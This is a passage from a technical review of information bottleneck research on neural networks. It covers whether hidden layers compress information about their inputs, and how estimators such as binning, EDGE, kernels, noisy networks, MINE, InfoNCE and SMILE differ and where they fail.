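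Those points also include uninteresting summaries. For example, a summary could give the correct label half of the time, at random, and otherwise leave a blank. For the ten digits, it would carry 1.66 bits about the input and 1.66 bits about the label, which puts it exactly on the curve, even though it doesn't group similar digits or find any structure in the images. So a layer's position on the curve doesn't prove that the layer is a useful summary.

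If a network makes no errors, there is also no tradeoff between compression and label information across its layers. When the last hidden layer determines every label correctly, it has all H(Y) bits of information about the label, and by the data processing inequality, so does every earlier layer. The layers can then differ only in how much information they retain about the input. This case is common because networks often reach zero error on their training data.

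Kolchinsky and colleagues show that all this approximately holds when the labels are only slightly random, as they are in the 2017 task. The inputs in that task carry 0.99 of a possible 1 bit about the label. A one-bit summary giving the more likely label keeps at least 0.95 bits of that, so the bottleneck curve rises by at most about 0.04 bits beyond one bit on the horizontal axis. Layers close to this part of the curve therefore face very little trade-off between compression and label information.

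They illustrated these points on MNIST, using a network with a layer of two neurons that had Gaussian noise added to keep I(X;T) finite. Varying β in the standard objective gave only three kinds of solution: no compression, the corner of the information bottleneck curve, and a layer that carried no information. Squaring the I(X;T) term made other points on the curve reachable, but the groupings there looked arbitrary. One solution put 1 and 7 in separate clusters and the other eight digits in a third, and repeated runs produced different groupings.

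When they trained the same network without any penalty on I(X;T), it classified the training images almost perfectly but kept about 11.5 bits about the input, although 3.3 would have been enough, so ordinary training had not pushed this layer to the corner. They point out that their theorems neither prove nor disprove that stochastic gradient descent favours compression. The theorems do undercut the idea that each layer settles at its own point on a trade-off.

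### Networks that cannot discard anything

Networks designed to be invertible provide a different kind of counterexample. One way to build an invertible layer is to split its input into two halves, a and b, and output a and b + F(a), where F can be any function, including a small network. Subtracting F(a) then recovers b exactly. In 2018 Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon presented an image classifier that is invertible up to its final classification step. Shwartz-Ziv writes in his thesis that it achieves state-of-the-art performance and that one can reconstruct the input from each layer regardless of the weights.

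In principle a tanh network also keeps all its inputs distinct, but the differences can become too small for a computer to store. An invertible design makes it practical to recover the input from the hidden layers, which shows that a good classifier doesn't have to lose information about the input until the final step, when it picks a class.

Shwartz-Ziv hypothesizes in reply that invertible networks gradually separate the relevant components of the input from the irrelevant ones, so that the final step can easily drop the irrelevant ones. This is plausible, but it changes the theory. If the hidden layers only rearrange the information, their true I(X;T) does not fall, and a different quantity has to describe what they learn. One candidate is the geometry of the activations. An invertible layer can move images of the same class very close together, which would lower their binned information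 even though every image remained recoverable.

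## Compression found again and explained as clustering, 2018 to 2022

Saxe and colleagues found no compression in the hidden layers of ReLU networks, but by the end of 2019 three other groups had found some. Each group used a different estimator, and they disagreed about which networks compress and whether compression helps. Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to the network, which makes the true mutual information finite. In their networks, the mutual information fell when inputs of the same class came to produce nearly the same activity. This clustering can also explain most of what the other groups measured.

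### Hashing

Noshad, Zeng and Hero (2018), in *Scalable Mutual Information Estimation using Dependence Graphs*, tested whether Saxe and colleagues had missed compression because their estimates were poor. They reported that the upper bound from pairwise distances was in some cases twice the lower bound. Their own estimator, EDGE, has four steps:

1. Divide every input value and every neuron's activity into intervals of width ε, starting from a random offset. Each input and each activity pattern then falls into one cell of a grid.
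2. Assign each cell at random to one of a limited number of buckets, in proportion to N. This is called hashing, and it spares the computer from listing the countless empty cells.
3. Count the samples in each input bucket, in each activity bucket and in each pair of buckets, and calculate the plug-in mutual information from these counts.
4. Repeat this for several values of ε and take a weighted average, with weights that cancel the largest errors due to the width of the intervals.

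The computing time grows in proportion to N, whereas comparing all pairs of inputs takes time proportional to N².

Noshad and colleagues applied EDGE to an MNIST network with the same layer sizes as the one Saxe and colleagues used, and averaged the results over 20 random starts. All the hidden layers compressed, by different amounts, with both tanh and ReLU. A second ReLU network also compressed, as did a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. The convolutional layers had nearly all the label information after very little training, so they showed hardly any fitting phase.

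The paper proves that EDGE's mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The proof assumes that the joint density of X and T is smooth and never exceeds the product of their separate densities by more than a fixed factor. In a deterministic layer with continuous inputs, each input has only one possible activity, so no such factor exists and the guarantee doesn't apply. For a fixed list of images, the true mutual information stays at log₂ N as long as the activities are distinct, so a falling curve can't be a more accurate estimate of it.

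More data would not remove the effect of the interval width either. The paper's formula makes the width, ε, proportional to N^(−1/2D), where N is the number of samples and D is the number of input values plus the number of neurons. For a 784-pixel image and a layer of 20 neurons, D is 804, and with 10,000 images N^(−1/2D) is 0.994. Halving the width would take 2¹⁶⁰⁸ times as many images, so in practice the analyst sets it. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) accordingly describes EDGE as a generalised version of the 2017 binning method.

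### Bins and noise that follow the activity

In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) addressed the objection that a fixed scale doesn't suit ReLU networks. In their networks, the largest activity differed between layers and epochs by as much as a factor of 100. If the bins are wide enough for the largest values, all the activity of some layers falls into the lowest bin.

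To fix this, they set new bins for each layer at each epoch. They pooled the activities of all the layer's neurons and placed the edges so that every bin held the same number of distinct values. Repeated values, such as the zeros of ReLU neurons, counted only once. They then replaced each neuron's activity with its bin and calculated the entropy of the resulting patterns. Like other equal-population bins, these don't depend on the overall scale of the activity.

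They also adapted the pairwise-distance method by setting the noise variance at each epoch to 0.001 times the layer's largest activity. This only partly removes the effect of scale. Doubling every activity doubles the distances but multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by only √2, so the inputs still become easier to tell apart.

Chelombiev and colleagues trained 50 networks per activation function on the 2017 task, each from a different random start. Tanh networks compressed the most. ReLU networks varied greatly. In one, two hidden layers lost information early in training and later gained some; in another, the hidden layers only gained information; in a third, the amount barely changed. These differences mostly cancelled out, so the average over the 50 ReLU networks was nearly level.

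Three other activation functions (ELU, Swish and centred softplus) showed compression on average, although none flattens at both ends. Centred softplus is softplus shifted to pass through zero, yet the two functions gave different amounts of compression. This shift does not affect the adaptive binning, so the difference must come from how the networks trained.

ReLU networks compressed strongly when Chelombiev and colleagues added an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. The compression came late in training, and larger penalties moved all the layers towards a single point in the information plane. Test accuracy kept rising, without the overfitting seen when there was no penalty. Smaller weights alone can't explain the fall in mutual information, because the bins used to estimate it shrink along with the activity. Geiger suggests that the penalty makes many ReLU neurons inactive, so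 they output zero for most inputs.

To compare compression with accuracy, Chelombiev and colleagues scored each layer by how far its final information lay below its maximum. Test accuracy correlated significantly with the score for the output layer, but not with the score for the hidden layers. Geiger finds the output-layer correlation plausible because a more confident network produces fewer distinct output patterns. The score misses compression that is later reversed. A layer that falls from 12 bits to 8 and then returns to 12 gets a score of zero, the same as one that never changes. Chelombiev and colleagues call the score ad hoc and say that they did not derive their estimators rigorously.

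### A kernel that uses the labels

Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019), in *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*, wanted a method that would work for large image classifiers. It starts from a table of similarities between the activities of N inputs. The entry for inputs i and j is

K_ij = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / σ²),

which is 1 for identical activities and almost 0 for distant ones. They divide the table by N and calculate its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_N, which describe how strongly the table, treated as a matrix, stretches space in each of its independent directions. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities in the entropy formula:

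S = −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ.

This is a special case of a matrix version of Rényi entropy, a family of measures that includes ordinary entropy. To compute the joint entropy of X and T, they multiply the similarity tables of the inputs and the activities entry by entry, rescale the product and apply the same formula. The mutual information is S(X) + S(T) − S(X,T).

Each batch had 100 inputs. If all 100 activities are far apart, every eigenvalue is 1/100 and S is 6.6 bits, the maximum. If they form ten tight, equal clusters, ten eigenvalues are 1/10, the rest are zero, and S is 3.3 bits. When the input table separates all the inputs, the estimated I(X;T) equals S(T). This estimate is therefore a soft count of groups, much like the pairwise-distance bound.

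*Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory* (Yu, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2018) used a similar method with a separate table for each filter. Multiplying many of these tables together produces numbers too close to zero to handle, so Wickstrøm and colleagues later treated the outputs of all filters as one long list of activations.

The result depends on the kernel width σ. Yu and colleagues set it with a rule of thumb. Wickstrøm and colleagues reasoned that a good kernel should reveal the classes, so they tried many widths for each layer and kept the one whose similarity table best matched a table of which inputs share a label. But this method selects the scale at which classes look most like clusters, so even the estimate of I(X;T) depends on the labels.

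With this method, a fully connected network trained on MNIST showed a fitting phase and then a compression phase, with either ReLU or tanh activations. The measured information hardly changed in most layers of a small convolutional network. The largest network tested was VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Several of its layers showed compression in measurements on the training images, but only the output layer did on the test images.

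Wickstrøm and colleagues also examined early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving, to prevent overfitting. In the MNIST network, a rule that stopped after five iterations without improvement would have ended training before several layers compressed. With a longer wait, some compression occurred before training stopped. They suggest that compression may be linked to overfitting, the opposite of the 2017 claim. The VGG16 results are an average of only two runs, so they are suggestive at best.

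### Noise that belongs to the network

All three groups measured deterministic networks, so their results depended on a scale that was not part of the network. Goldfeld and colleagues defined a network in which each hidden layer computes

T = f(T_previous) + Z,

where f is the layer's usual calculation and Z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each neuron. The next layer receives the noisy activity, during training and in use.

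They checked whether such networks resemble ordinary ones by training convolutional networks on MNIST from eight random starts. The table gives the average number of errors on the 10,000 validation images.

| Noise σ during training | Errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 |

With low noise, the hidden activities were also similar to those of the deterministic network. However, this comparison used networks with the noise switched off at test time. The table therefore shows that a little noise during training barely affects what the network learns, but it does not show how well the network performs with the noise on.

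To estimate I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X), they run the N inputs through the noisy network up to the layer of interest and record its activity before its own noise is added. They know the distribution of that noise exactly, so they place a Gaussian of width σ on each recorded activity and calculate H(T), the entropy of the mixture, by random sampling. For H(T|X), they run each input through the network many times, because noise in earlier layers makes the activity vary between runs. They calculate the entropy for each input in the same way and take the average.

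For tanh layers, the average error in nats is at most

[8c^d + d ln(1 + 1/σ²)] / (4√N),

where c is a constant greater than 1. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, which is the best possible rate. But each additional neuron multiplies the first term by c, so keeping the same error takes c² times as many samples. No estimator can avoid exponential growth of this kind. With σ near 0.1, Goldfeld and colleagues calculate that their method needs at least 2^(0.99d) samples to make the bias negligible for every possible distribution. That is about 900,000 for 20 neurons and 800 trillion for 50.

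In practice they used far fewer samples and trusted the estimate once it stopped changing, although they warn in their appendix that repeated estimates can agree with one another and still be far from the true value. The noise was part of the network, but they sometimes chose more of it than was best for the network because more noise makes estimation easier.

### A neuron as a noisy channel

Goldfeld and colleagues compare a noisy layer to a radio link, where the sender transmits one of several signal levels and the receiver picks up that level plus noise. The mutual information is roughly the logarithm of the number of groups of levels the receiver can tell apart.

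Their smallest example is one tanh neuron with σ = 0.01 and four equally likely inputs. Inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and input 3 to the other. During training, the neuron's steepest point moves to near 2.3, between the classes, and its weight grows throughout. The values below follow from this setting.

| Weight | Activities for inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 | I(X;T) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
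| 0.3 | −0.92, −0.76, −0.37, 0.21 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −1.00, −1.00, −0.86, 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00, 0.97 | 0.8 |

The information rises as the four activities separate, then falls in two steps as the inputs −1 and later 1 join −3 at the flat end of the curve. Both falls are real losses, because the noise is in the neuron's output and no later layer could recover which of the three inputs the neuron received.

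With much more noise, the three inputs of the first class can never be told apart, so the information only rises as the two classes move apart, even though the same clustering occurs. Whether a noisy network shows compression therefore still depends on the noise level, but here that level is a property of the network itself.

### Clustering in whole networks

Goldfeld and colleagues then added noise to the network from the 2017 task. With tanh neurons and σ = 0.005, it classified 97% of the test patterns correctly, and I(X;T) rose and then fell in several layers. The fifth hidden layer has three neurons, so its activity can be plotted as points in a cube. I(X;T) for this layer grew until about epoch 28, while the points spread out along a curve. Around epoch 80 the points began to cluster and I(X;T) dropped, and later the clusters moved into opposite corners of the cube as the neurons saturated.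 In the deeper layers, inputs of the same class also moved closer together. With σ = 0.01, the neurons still saturated and the points still clustered, but compression was very mild.

To test whether clustering caused the fall, they added a step to training that keeps each neuron's weight vector close to length 1 and the vectors of different neurons nearly perpendicular. Few neurons saturated, no tight clusters formed, and compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations. Test accuracy was 98%, slightly higher than before.

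The loss on test patterns, which also depends on how confident the wrong answers are, differed more. It began to rise at about epoch 3,200 in the original network, while two layers were still compressing, but did not rise in the network with restricted weights. This is another example of good generalisation without compression, but it doesn't show that compression is harmful, because restricting the weights may have improved generalisation in some other way.

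Clustering can also occur without saturation. A linear version of the network lost information too, as its layers mapped the inputs into fewer dimensions and formed several clusters, though it reached only 89% accuracy. ReLU networks showed almost no compression because many activations gathered at zero while the positive ones kept spreading out, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

Goldfeld and colleagues also looked for clustering in a deterministic convolutional network trained on MNIST. Even with only two bins per neuron, the binned entropy of every layer stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits, because two inputs rarely fall in the same bin for every neuron of a wide layer. The information plane therefore showed no sign of clustering, but two other measures did. The entropy of single neurons in the third layer fell by an average of at least 0.002 nats per epoch, or nearly 0.4 bits over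 the 128 epochs. In the third and fourth layers, distances within a class were clearly smaller than distances between classes after just one epoch.

### Eight points on a line

In the noisy version of the 2017 network, binned entropy rose and fell with I(X;T), although the values differed. A small example shows why binned entropy measures clustering in a deterministic network too. It has eight equally likely inputs, four each from classes A and B, and one neuron whose range from −1 to 1 is divided into eight equal bins. The activities for class B are positive and mirror those for class A.

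| Arrangement | Activities for class A | Binned entropy | Exact I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | −0.90, −0.60, −0.40, −0.10 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Partly clustered | −0.80, −0.70, −0.60, −0.55 | 1.8 bits | 3 bits |
| Tightly clustered | −0.68, −0.66, −0.64, −0.62 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Spread out, then divided by 10 | −0.09, −0.06, −0.04, −0.01 | 1 bit | 3 bits |

As the activations within each class move closer together, more inputs share a bin and the binned entropy falls to 1 bit, just enough to identify the class. The eight inputs could still be told apart from the exact activity. The next layer receives that exact activity, and with large enough weights it could spread the four inputs of a class out again.

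In the last row, every activity is ten times smaller and no clusters have formed, but the result is again 1 bit. Comparing distances distinguishes this shrinkage from clustering. The average distance within a class is 43% of the average distance between classes in both the first and last rows, but only 3% when the classes are tightly clustered.

### Twenty studies and one common property

Geiger's 2020 review compares 20 studies that tracked information during training. Six found compression, five found none, and nine had mixed results. The table groups some of the main results for hidden layers by estimator and activation function. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve like tanh, but it runs from 0 to 1.

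| Estimator | Tanh or sigmoid | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-width bins | Falls in small networks | Mostly rises |
| Bins adapted to each layer and epoch | Falls | Depends on the random start |
| Pairwise distances, fixed noise | Falls in small networks, but not in a 200-layer one | Rises or stays level |
| Nearest neighbours | Falls in several layers | Does not fall |
| Hashing | Falls | Falls |
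| Kernel, width from a rule of thumb | Rises | – |
| Kernel, width chosen with the labels | Falls in fully connected networks | Falls in fully connected networks |

The studies also differ in their networks, datasets and training methods, so the table doesn't show the effect of the estimator alone. Geiger's main point is that information planes made with different estimators show different quantities, even though their axes have the same labels. A ReLU curve can therefore rise in one study and fall in another without the results contradicting each other.

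The estimators all depend on distances between activities. Geiger concludes that compression in deterministic networks is usually geometric, meaning that the activities form dense clusters or the whole set shrinks. Goldfeld and colleagues had emphasised only clustering. Layer size also affects the estimates. In one network, the information estimated by binning rose from a layer of two neurons to the next layer of twelve, because twelve neurons have many more combinations of bins.

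Estimates of the label information can also be badly wrong. Geiger cites a study in which a network classified about 97% of MNIST digits correctly, but the estimated I(T;Y) of its last layer was only about 1 bit. By Fano's inequality, a theorem that links accuracy to information, that accuracy on ten equally common classes requires about 3 bits. Geiger suspects that too much added noise or too little data caused the error.

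The review finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one. It still recommends the information plane as a summary of a layer's geometry, provided the analyst takes the estimator into account. Basirat, Geiger and Roth (2021) used it this way in *A Geometric Perspective on Information Plane Analysis* to study regularisation and underfitting, with both fixed and adaptive bins.

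### An artefact or a real change under the wrong name

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy call the changing curves of deterministic networks an artefact of binning, but they also write that the binned values contain meaningful information about the network's activity. Both statements are correct, because only the first is about mutual information. The apparent drop in mutual information in the 2017 network was an artefact.

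But the falling values did reflect a movement of the activities. The noisy version of the network supports the view that this movement was clustering, because its I(X;T) fell as the clusters tightened. For the tanh network, the 2017 study therefore appears to have found a real change but mislabeled it.

This conclusion doesn't extend to every published curve, because with fixed bins or noise, a change of scale alone can move the estimate. Chelombiev and colleagues used adaptive bins, which rule that out, so the compression they found in some ReLU networks is better evidence that the arrangement of the activities changed. Wickstrøm and colleagues used the labels to set the kernel width, and part of the apparent clustering may come from that choice. In all these cases, measuring distances within and between classes would be a more direct test and wouldn't require an estimate in bits.

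If the compression is clustering by class, some of it is expected near the output, because a classifier has to give similar outputs to all images of a cat. Such clustering is not evidence that the network has found an optimal trade-off between compression and prediction.

Later research studies an extreme form of clustering called neural collapse. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes it as a state late in training in which the activations of each class converge to their average and the averages of different classes move as far apart as possible. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves a bound on a layer's superfluous information in terms of how much the activations vary within each class, and uses the bound to explain the late compression phase.

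*Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026), however, uses a toy model to show that clustering and low mutual information need not occur together. In a noisy layer, I(X;T) depends on how large the distances between activations are relative to the noise, whereas neural collapse depends on how large the distances within classes are relative to those between classes. Strong noise can make the information low even if the classes are loosely spread, and weak enough noise can leave nearly every input distinguishable even if the clusters are tight.

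## Estimators that are themselves trained networks, 2018 to 2026

Estimators based on bins or distances become impractical in wide layers, so since 2018 many researchers have trained a second network, called a critic, to estimate the information. The critic learns to distinguish true pairs, each an input x with the activity t it produced, from shuffled pairs, in which t came from another, randomly chosen input. If T carried no information about X, the two kinds of pair would look alike and no critic could separate them. The better a critic separates them, the more information T must carry about X.

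### The bound behind MINE

The critic gives every pair a score, f(x, t). The ideal score is the logarithm of how much more often the pair turns up among true pairs than among shuffled ones, ln[p(x,t) / p(x)p(t)], because its average over the true pairs is exactly I(X;T). A trained critic only approximates this, but every critic gives a lower bound (in nats):

I(X;T) ≥ average of f over true pairs − ln(average of e^f over shuffled pairs).

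The critic implies an estimate, q, of the distribution of true pairs. It is calculated by multiplying the probability of each shuffled pair by e^f and dividing by the average of e^f over shuffled pairs, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The mutual information equals the right-hand side of the formula plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and q. Because a divergence is never negative, the right-hand side is a lower bound, and it is exact when q matches the true distribution.

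*MINE* (2018), by Belghazi and colleagues, trains a network, called the critic, to maximize Donsker and Varadhan's lower bound on mutual information. For any given critic, this bound is at least as tight as the main alternative.

Suppose eight equally likely inputs produce eight distinct activities, so that I(X;T) is 3 bits, and the critic gives matching pairs a score of a and all others 0. One shuffled pair in eight matches by chance, so the bound is a − ln(7/8 + e^a/8) nats. This is 0 bits at a = 0, 2.0 bits at a = 2 and 2.9 bits at a = 5, and it approaches 3 bits from below as a grows.

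With 2²⁰ inputs instead of eight, the true value is 20 bits and only about one shuffled pair in a million matches, so a sample of a thousand shuffled pairs will almost certainly contain no match. The average of e^f is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and the formula returns a. Training can raise a without limit, and the "lower bound" rises with it. The inequality holds for exact averages, but the sample average misses the rare matches that would make the second term grow with a.

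Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, give a lower bound on the variance of the average of e^f over n shuffled pairs. Even with the ideal critic f, for which this average should equal 1, the variance is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the mutual information in nats. At 10 bits and 128 shuffled pairs, this lower bound is about 8. Each extra bit of information roughly doubles the number of shuffled pairs needed to keep the bound the same.

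Their remedy, SMILE, clips e^f in the second term to between e^−τ and e^τ, where the analyst chooses τ. On simulated data, this cut the variance by nearly a factor of 100 compared with a related unclipped estimator, with similar bias. But a clipped estimate can exceed the true mutual information, so SMILE is not a lower bound.

### InfoNCE and the size of the batch

InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in 2018, turns the task into a multiple-choice test. A batch contains B true pairs. For each input in the batch, the critic scores all B activities and converts the scores into probabilities by dividing each e^f by their sum. The estimate in bits is

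log₂ B + average of log₂(probability given to the right activity).

With 256 pairs, a critic that assigns every activity the same probability gives the correct one 1/256, and the estimate is zero. If the critic always gives the correct activity a probability of one half, the estimate is 7 bits, and if it always gives it a probability of 1, the estimate is 8 bits. For B pairs, the estimate is log₂ B plus the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct activity. That logarithm is never positive, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ B, however large the true information is.

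The proof that InfoNCE is a lower bound reuses the argument behind MINE. If the input were paired with activities unrelated to it, each of the B activities would get a probability of 1/B on average, so B times the probability would average exactly 1 and is already a valid reweighting. InfoNCE therefore doesn't have to estimate anything from rare events, which makes it much more stable than MINE. However, the critic has to compute B² scores per batch, or 65,536 for 256 pairs. To measure 20 bits, a batch would need about a million pairs and a trillion scores.

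For a deterministic layer that keeps 10,000 test images distinct, the true mutual information between input and layer stays at 13.3 bits, but InfoNCE with batches of 256 can't give an estimate above 8 bits. If training moves the activations for each class closer together, a critic of limited size may fail to separate them, and the estimate will then fall even though the true value hasn't changed. The critic's resolution therefore affects the estimate much as bin width does in a binned estimator, but it is harder to report because it depends on the critic's design and how long it was trained.

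### A ceiling on guaranteed lower bounds

In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved that the number of samples limits how high any lower bound that has to work for every distribution can go. Suppose a procedure takes N samples and returns a number that, for every distribution, has at least a 99% probability of not exceeding the true information. If N is at least 50, that number will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96%. This limit is about 34 bits for 10,000 samples and 47 bits for a million. Doubling the number of samples adds 2 bits, so a guarantee of 100 bits would take roughly 90 trillion samples.

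Mutual information never exceeds entropy, so a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. The proof compares 1,000 samples from a distribution with very high entropy, such as one over all possible photographs, with 1,000 samples from a substitute distribution. The substitute keeps the probabilities of the 34 million most probable values and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another 34 million, which limits its entropy to 26 bits. Under either distribution, the chance that any of the rarer values appears twice among the samples is about 1.5% or less. The two sets of samples therefore show the same pattern of repeats, and without prior knowledge of the distribution, that pattern is the only evidence about entropy they contain. A procedure that must report less than 26 bits for the substitute must also report less than 26 bits for the photographs.

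McAllester and Stratos derived a stricter limit of ln N for bounds that, like MINE, rely on N shuffled samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates this limit as a sample size that has to grow exponentially with the mutual information. The result contradicted a theorem in *MINE* that far fewer samples are enough for accurate estimates. McAllester and Stratos traced the discrepancy to a misapplied inequality in the theorem's proof. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) later proved error bounds for MINE that also account for the limited size of the critic.

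The theorem limits what can be guaranteed, but an estimate without a guarantee may still be good. McAllester and Stratos suggested training two models, one that predicts X without T and one that predicts X from T. Each model's cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, is at least as high as the corresponding entropy. The difference between the two cross-entropies estimates H(X) − H(X|T), but it may be too high or too low.

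They compared this with the critics on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, drawing 128 new samples at each of 3,000 training steps. The values below are in bits.

| True information | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 13.5 | 7.0 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 49.9 | 7.0 | 150.3 |

InfoNCE cannot exceed log₂ 128, or 7 bits. MINE gives higher estimates because it isn't a guaranteed bound on so few samples, and McAllester and Stratos warn that its good runs are unrepresentative. All the methods benefited from being tuned against the true mutual information. The difference-of-entropies estimator had a further advantage in the table because its models correctly assumed Gaussian data, although a version that assumed the wrong distribution did about as well.

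On real text, the same method gave about 120 bits between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. For randomly matched articles and sentences, it gave about −2.5 bits. Mutual information cannot be negative, so this estimate indicates the size of the error, at least when the true value is near zero.

### Tests without a known answer

Nobody knows the true mutual information for images and network layers, so Song and Ermon proposed checking whether an estimator's results satisfy the basic properties of mutual information. They used photographs and handwritten digits as X and the top rows of the same image as the second variable.

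- With no rows visible, the estimate should be zero, and it should never fall as more rows appear.
- Adding a second copy of the image, together with a smaller part of the rows already visible, should leave the estimate unchanged.
- Two unrelated images, each with its own top rows, should give twice the information of one.

The critics mostly passed the first test. MINE failed the second on the digits, possibly for numerical reasons. None of the critics passed the third except when very few rows were visible. With many rows, their estimate for two images was about the same as for one, when it should have been double. A method that modelled the probabilities of the images directly gave estimates that doubled almost perfectly but were inaccurate when the information was low. In a later run on the digits, *DEMI* (2020) found that InfoNCE's estimates rose most steadily overall with the number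 of rows, while those from SMILE without clipping varied too much.

The failure to double is a serious problem for plotting a layer's information over training, because an estimator that can't distinguish one image's worth of information from two could also miss a layer losing half of its information. Song and Ermon concluded that training networks to maximise these estimates may work in practice for reasons that have little to do with mutual information.

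### Compressing the data before measuring

Another approach is to reduce the data's dimension until the older estimators work again. An image of a rectangle may have a thousand pixels, but four numbers can be enough to describe it. If the compression to those numbers is invertible, the mutual information stays the same.

*Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* develops this idea by compressing the data with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and learns to reconstruct it. An improved nearest-neighbour estimator then measures the entropy of the compressed data. In tests on 5,000 pairs of synthetic images with known mutual information, this combination gave the best results, and MINE, with a critic as complex as the autoencoder, did worse.

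Compression in practice loses information, and the study proves that it can lose all the information about the label. For example, data may vary widely in one direction that is unrelated to the label and only slightly in another that determines it. A compressor that keeps one number and minimises reconstruction error will keep the unrelated direction. The information about the label can therefore be arbitrarily large before compression and zero afterwards.

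The study then applied the method to a five-layer convolutional network that classifies MNIST digits. The network itself added small random noise after each layer, which kept the true information finite. The analysis reduced the images and each layer's activity to four numbers each. Information about the input rose and fell several times during training, and the number of times differed between layers. The study found no clear large-scale compression phase. The first switch from fitting to compression came when the error began to drop faster, whereas in the 2017 account compression starts once the error has levelled off.

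Four numbers are few for summarising a layer's activity. Earlier work cited in the study estimates that MNIST digits have 12 or 13 dimensions, or 3 to 10 if only the main features are counted. A layer's curve can therefore move because its activity has become easier or harder to summarise in four numbers, even if the information the layer holds has not changed. The irregular phases are weak evidence about this network, but they count against the idea that any sound estimator would reveal the two phases reported in 2017.

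### Accurate estimates from 256 samples

In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) asked when critics succeed with as few samples as experiments usually provide. In their main test, ten pairs of correlated hidden variables share 4 bits of information. Two fixed random networks turn each side into 500 numbers, and the estimator receives only those numbers.

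Most earlier tests had supplied fresh data at every training step. With a fixed data set, the critic starts to memorise the data. Its estimate on the training pairs climbs smoothly past the true value, while its estimate on held-out pairs rises, peaks and collapses. Abdelaleem and colleagues stop at the peak of the held-out curve but report the *training* estimate from that point. They argue that a critic fitted to one sample scores lower on another on average, so the held-out value is too low if the critic is nearly ideal. They call the proof loose, and it assumes that the critic is nearly ideal, which is what one would like to establish. The better support is that the rule worked in their simulations.

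The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Begin with InfoNCE. If the result is close to the logarithm of the batch size, enlarge the batch or change to SMILE.
2. Use a critic that summarises each variable in k numbers and compares the two summaries. Increase k until the estimate stops rising.
3. Split the data into γ separate parts, for γ from 1 to 10, and average the estimates from the parts.
4. Plot the averages against γ. If the points lie close to a straight line, extend it to γ = 0, which corresponds to unlimited data.
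5. If the line bends, drop the smallest parts and try again. If too little of the range remains, report that no reliable estimate is possible.

The fourth step is the old extrapolation from neuroscience, except that Abdelaleem and colleagues don't fit a parabola. If the curve bends strongly, they give up on the extrapolation, because a large quadratic term suggests that later terms are large too.

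With 256 samples of 500-dimensional data, the estimate was 4.1 ± 0.2 bits, against a true value of 4. With 16,384 samples it was 3.7 ± 0.1, which is too low by more than the stated error. Nearest-neighbour estimates on the same data stayed between 1 and 2.8 bits. A method that first compressed each variable separately gave 0.65 bits for the small sample and 1.6 for the large one. When the true information was 8 bits, InfoNCE could not exceed 7 bits because the batches had 128 pairs, and SMILE gave estimates that were far too high with large samples. SMILE was accurate when its critic was modified to produce slightly random summaries, with a penalty to keep them from becoming too specific.

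The method succeeds because the dependence involves only ten hidden dimensions. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 hidden dimensions, the critic recovered only part of the information, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 hidden dimensions, that many samples were far too few. For a simple Gaussian model, they calculate that the number of samples needed to detect any information grows with the square of the number of hidden dimensions, divided by the information. The number of recorded dimensions has much less effect on how many samples are needed.

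They also tried real images. Each pair contained two different MNIST images of the same digit, one rotated and rescaled and the other covered in noise. The images share only the digit's class, so the true value is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. They obtained 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs, but fewer than about 4,000 pairs would have given too low a value. On small colour photographs, the estimates were still rising at 100,000 pairs. They levelled off quickly as pairs were added when a network already trained on such photographs processed the images first, so most of the data had been needed for learning to process images.

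The built-in checks can miss inaccurate estimates. In one of the 40 standard test cases, a spiral pattern in three dimensions, a small critic gave 1.00 ± 0.06 bits when the true value was 1.47. The line was straight and the result passed as reliable. A larger critic gave 1.43 ± 0.07. Extrapolation removes the error from having too few samples, but not the error from using a critic too simple for the data, which more samples can't fix. Abdelaleem and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line doesn't prove the estimate is accurate in that case.

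All of these tests use finite mutual information values of about 10 bits or less. The results are encouraging for estimating a layer's information about a label, which rarely exceeds a few bits, but they don't help with a deterministic layer's information about its input, because in the standard cases that quantity is either infinite or a known constant.

### Which data defeat which estimator

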